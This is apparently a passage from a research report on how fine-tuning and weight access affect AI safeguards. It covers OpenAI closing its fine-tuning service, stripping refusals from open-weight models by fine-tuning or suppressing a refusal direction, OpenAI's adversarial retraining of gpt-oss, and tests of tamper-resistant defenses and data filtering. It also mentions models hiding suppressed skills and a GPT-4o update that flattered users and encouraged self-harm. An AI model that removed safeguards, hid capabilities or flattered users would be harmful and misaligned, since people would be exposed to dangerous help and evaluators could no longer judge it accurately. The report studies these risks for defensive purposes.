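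With this method, five passes over the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's harmful rate only from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the paper reports that longer training did not weaken the protection. The team also compared the method with nine other defenses on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples. Standard training gave a harmful rate of 97.4%. Methods that prepare the model in advance left a rate of 27% to 35%, and methods that repair it afterward left 5% to 15%. Safety-preserving fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, and the model solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 84.9% under standard training. The method needed about 28% more computing time.

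These are the developers' own tests, on models far smaller than the leading hosted ones. The main experiments used openly harmful examples and ordinary tasks, not data designed to defeat this defense. The developers also did not check whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. That check matters because some of the models ended up much safer than they started, including Mistral, whose harmful rate fell from 23.6% to 4.2% after training on code. It isn't known whether any provider uses the method.

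### Testing the finished model

A test before release can catch damage that the other two defenses miss, whatever its cause. The 13-minute check in Fraser and colleagues' log is an example, and they call it an appropriate and responsible step. But their results show how misleading a single test can be. A model near the pass mark could pass or fail by luck, so a provider would need to repeat the test, ideally at the least favorable settings customers can choose. A test also covers only the requests it contains, so providers have reason to keep monitoring a model while it is in use.

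It is hard to say how well OpenAI's defenses worked together against someone who meant harm. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study that removed GPT-4's protections with 340 harmful examples, but they used only harmless data in their own tests. Their results show that well-meaning customers were less likely to weaken a model's protections by accident in 2025 than in 2023, though they leave open whether ten harmful examples would still have worked.

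### OpenAI closes the service

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced the closure and stopped letting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model start. On July 2, it also stopped new training for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

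Many of these models may not remain available for long. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both will leave OpenAI's developer platform on January 14, 2027, eight days after training ends. The site's December checklist, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), still listed the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who trains one of these models in the last week might therefore be able to use it for only days.

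OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its public notice. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI explained the decision to developers in an email that pointed to its newest models. Tessl's own summary is that frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. Replies in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suggest that the email mentioned how well models from GPT-5.5 onward follow instructions. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, speculated that OpenAI wanted to save money.

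The explanation departs from what OpenAI said in 2025, when it compared a GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to having one tailored. It also resembles the first half of the claim, that a better prompt will bring out what the user needs. That is probably true for many customers; one instruction restored GPT-5's restraint, for example. But a model that generally follows instructions well can still have lost a particular skill that no instruction restores, and its users would then have no way to train it back.

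### Who still offers fine-tuning

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, and kept fine-tuning open there for longer. In a February post on the company's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that existing customers could keep training both models. The extension does not help evaluators who were not already customers. Zhang and colleagues also name Anthropic and Google as vendors of fine-tuning services, but do not list the models that customers can train.

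Other services, such as Tinker, which Sheikh used to repair damaged reasoning, rent out computers and software for training models whose weights are public. Much as with OpenAI's service, the customer uploads examples and gets back a changed model. If OpenAI rejects a training file for GPT-4.1, the customer can't train that model elsewhere unless a partner such as Microsoft offers it. When one of these other services rejects a file, though, she can download the weights and train the model herself. Screening may stop misuse of the service's own computers, but it can't stop her from removing the model's refusals elsewhere.

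### What the closure takes away

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which was used to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, could also restore lost skills, because in both cases a few examples change whether the model does something it is already able to do. About 100 examples were enough to restore tool calls in Goedel Prover, though its users had access to the weights. Fine-tuning on correct answers was the most reliable way to recover skills that researchers had deliberately hidden.

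Closing the service therefore removes both a way to attack models and a way to test them. Once training ends, outsiders can no longer weaken an OpenAI model's refusals by uploading examples to OpenAI. An evaluator who suspects that the model is hiding a dangerous skill can't upload demonstrations either, and has to rely on prompts or ask OpenAI to run the training. The loss is limited because the service had already fallen behind OpenAI's newest models. According to a customer in the first forum thread, it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on example answers and o4-mini for training on rewards.

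## Open-weight models: safety behavior removed by the user

OpenAI can close its fine-tuning service because the weights have never left its servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off fine-tuning this way. It also loses most of the safeguards that protect models like Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose classifiers run on the provider's machines. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, but users can run the model without it.

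*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases from 2025 to illustrate how developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. When outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

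The main safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse, and the user can change that too. In his talk on jailbreaks, Davies said that AISI had seen "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights, though he did not quantify the difference. Hours of expert work would be a poor measure here, because someone only has to remove a model's refusals once. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download one of these instead of the original.

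### Two ways to stop a model refusing

A user can remove safety behavior by training the model further, as in the 2023 experiment that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples. A user can also remove it without training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers found a direction for refusal by comparing chat models' average internal states on harmful and harmless requests, much as Le and colleagues did with password-locked models. The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers suppressed this direction. When the researchers strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. A user can make the suppression permanent by building it into the weights.

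Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of unclear questions. Each set had its own direction, although the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which reducing refusals of harmless requests also reduced refusals of harmful ones. The paper explains this with a shared core of features for refusing, plus others that shape how the model words each kind of refusal. It also found that some components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction, so suppressing one may not remove every refusal.

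### How the safety gap grows with size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what refusals had been holding back. Their software, from FAR.AI, removes a model's safeguards by either method and tests the model before and after on three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them.
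- **Compliance** is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The researchers had another model write 1,111 of these and published them without answers.
- **Quality** is a model judge's rating of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The toolkit multiplies the first two to estimate what the researchers call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

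The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the stripped model and the original. The researchers measured it in five Llama 3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion).

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. The table shows what those figures imply if the smallest and largest models both complied with 5% of requests before removal and 95% after. These compliance rates are round numbers for illustration, not the measured rates for each model.

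| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Effective dangerous capability, original | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective dangerous capability, stripped | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

With safeguards on, the two models look almost equally harmless, so a developer who tested only the released versions would conclude that making the model 400 times larger had added almost no danger. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied much more often than the others even before anyone altered it.

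The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. Guessing on every question would score about 25%, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of training data, found that always picking the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%. The smallest Llama's 55% may therefore reflect little knowledge of the subject. Correcting for guessing makes the growth with model size steeper. As a fraction of the range between chance and a perfect score, the result doubles from (55 − 25) / 75 = 0.4 to (85 − 25) / 75 = 0.8.

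Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, their estimate is too high.

The quality ratings show a loss similar to the jailbreak tax. Fine-tuning the Llama models on 51 harmful examples typically lowered the quality of their trivia answers by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Suppressing the refusal direction, which is cheaper, had almost no effect on the quality of trivia answers.

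The researchers' eight high-end graphics processors were not enough to remove safety behavior from the largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with the toolkit. They therefore fine-tuned a compressed copy separately and did not try the second method on it. Size can keep amateurs from altering the biggest models themselves, but they can still use a copy that someone else has altered.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

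Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained a near-final version of the 120-billion-parameter model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods.

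They first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and with slight adjustments to the training settings, it kept its scores on general tests such as difficult science questions. The paper covers this result in one short paragraph because earlier work had already shown that refusals can be removed from open models. Most of the study concerns the harder task of making the model more skilled.

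For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it public and internal datasets. To make it better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they gave it real protocols with errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model.

The retrained model scored higher on many biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool rather than to new biological skill. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On debugging protocols, where refusals had not been the problem, the retrained model still fell short of human experts, even though the training targeted that weakness.

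Cybersecurity is a cleaner test of added skill because gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so training had no refusals to remove. After training on 264 exercises, the model scored slightly higher on a harder, professional set, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks that required a chain of steps, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

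Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. The model had already been trained extensively for this kind of work, so more of the same training did little. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts or choosing the best of several proposed steps, added at most four percentage points. Trying again helped more, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

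### What the comparisons can show

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below "High" on its own risk scale. At "High", a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

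OpenAI also tested three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of its own biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra training. But on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than all three.

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous the retrained gpt-oss was relative to them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what attackers already had. The evidence on absolute risk is weaker, because the tools were simple and the training data were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown software flaws, for instance. Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed some of what the model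 could do. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, and it did not publish the altered model for others to test.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited capabilities. Extensive safety training had taught it to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals offered almost no protection against an attacker who could retrain it.

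That kind of case weakens as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to the previous one, because a series of small increases could eventually cross a dangerous threshold.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, listed seven companies that had released weights, including Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It found no safeguards designed to resist tampering in any of their open models. It is therefore much less clear how dangerous the strongest open models of 2026 would be without their refusals than it was for gpt-oss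 in 2025.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last after a user changes the weights. Some simulate an attack during safety training and train the model to keep refusing afterward. Others, such as circuit breaking, scramble the model's internal states on harmful subjects. The developer has to apply these methods before releasing the model.

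Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack defenses of this kind, the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, though developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. It tested 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, because a defense can appear to work when the attacker has chosen poor settings. An automated grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

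The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without this rule, they could push Qwen3-8B to a high harmfulness score, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, leaving it much less able to help with the harmful requests it accepted.

Even with the rule, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A defense called TAR lowered Llama 3's highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Another defense, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after training on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average under deliberate attack.

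Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defenses on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The defenses did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. A carefully tuned version of one defense, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Under a full-strength attack, no version of the two defenses they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Such methods might help a well-meaning company avoid weakening its model's safety behavior by accident, but they did not stop someone from removing it deliberately.

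In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of their 8-billion-parameter counterparts under the same kind of attack. These models are still much smaller than the strongest open models.

Even a defense that resisted fine-tuning would not be enough. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two defenses designed to withstand hostile training could fail against methods that involve no training. They say the likely reason is that the defenses suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

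### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they flagged documents using a list of keywords. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 10% of documents. For the milder filter, the researchers ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and put back those it classified as harmless. The full filtering process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

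The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored about as well as guessing on a version of the WMDP biology questions that prevents a model from comparing the answer options. Applying circuit breaking to an unfiltered model gave similar results. A difference between the two approaches appeared only when the researchers changed the weights.

They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back any biological knowledge in the filtered models.

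This fits the distinction between a suppressed capability and one the model never had. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place, so a little training on almost any data can uncover it. A model trained on filtered data has much less knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. Filtering lowers the reference score in the recovery share, which leaves little hidden performance for any method to recover.

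The hostile training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far more than earlier studies of such defenses had used but a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. Nobody knows how the filtered models would fare against an attacker with that budget. The researchers measured factual knowledge in small models that had not been trained as chatbots, but a model needs more than facts to help with a real project.

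Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defense they tested.

How much that weakens the protection is uncertain. The model may add little if the user can find the right paper and read it herself, but knowing what to search for and which results to trust is part of expertise. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a field may be worse at searching it, as human novices are, but they say nobody has tested this directly in large models.

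Results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. After training both models to stop refusing, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. This does not necessarily conflict with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their keywords caught, whereas OpenAI left about half the text in those datasets. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

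According to the same review, filtering seems to work for large scientific fields, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering out knowledge of hacking would also make a model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

### What remains of the difference in access

Someone running a downloaded model can both prompt and train it, so the claim's distinction between prompting and training no longer describes a difference in access. The two methods differ in how much money, data and skill they take.

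Removing safety behavior and recovering a suppressed skill took similarly small amounts of training data in these two cases. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 examples to remove refusals, and 100 examples brought back tool calls in Goedel Prover. Prompting requires no training, but instructions had not restored the tool calls. Casper and colleagues note that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defense that resists thousands of training steps, although finding suitable training data could be harder.

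Adding a skill that an open model lacks takes much more data and training than removing its refusals, whether the original developer left the skill out on purpose or never managed to teach it. OpenAI spent heavily on expert data and training but got little new hacking ability from gpt-oss, while removing the model's refusals took one short stage of training.

Many ordinary users can still prompt open models but not train them. Large open models need expensive hardware, so people often use them through a hosting company, which can add its own filters and refuse to run altered copies. But a user who wants a model without refusals can download an altered copy that someone else has published, if it is small enough to run at home.

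Casper and colleagues suggest that developers keep control for longer by releasing a model in stages. A developer could, for example, first let outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers and see what they try to do with it before deciding whether to release the weights.
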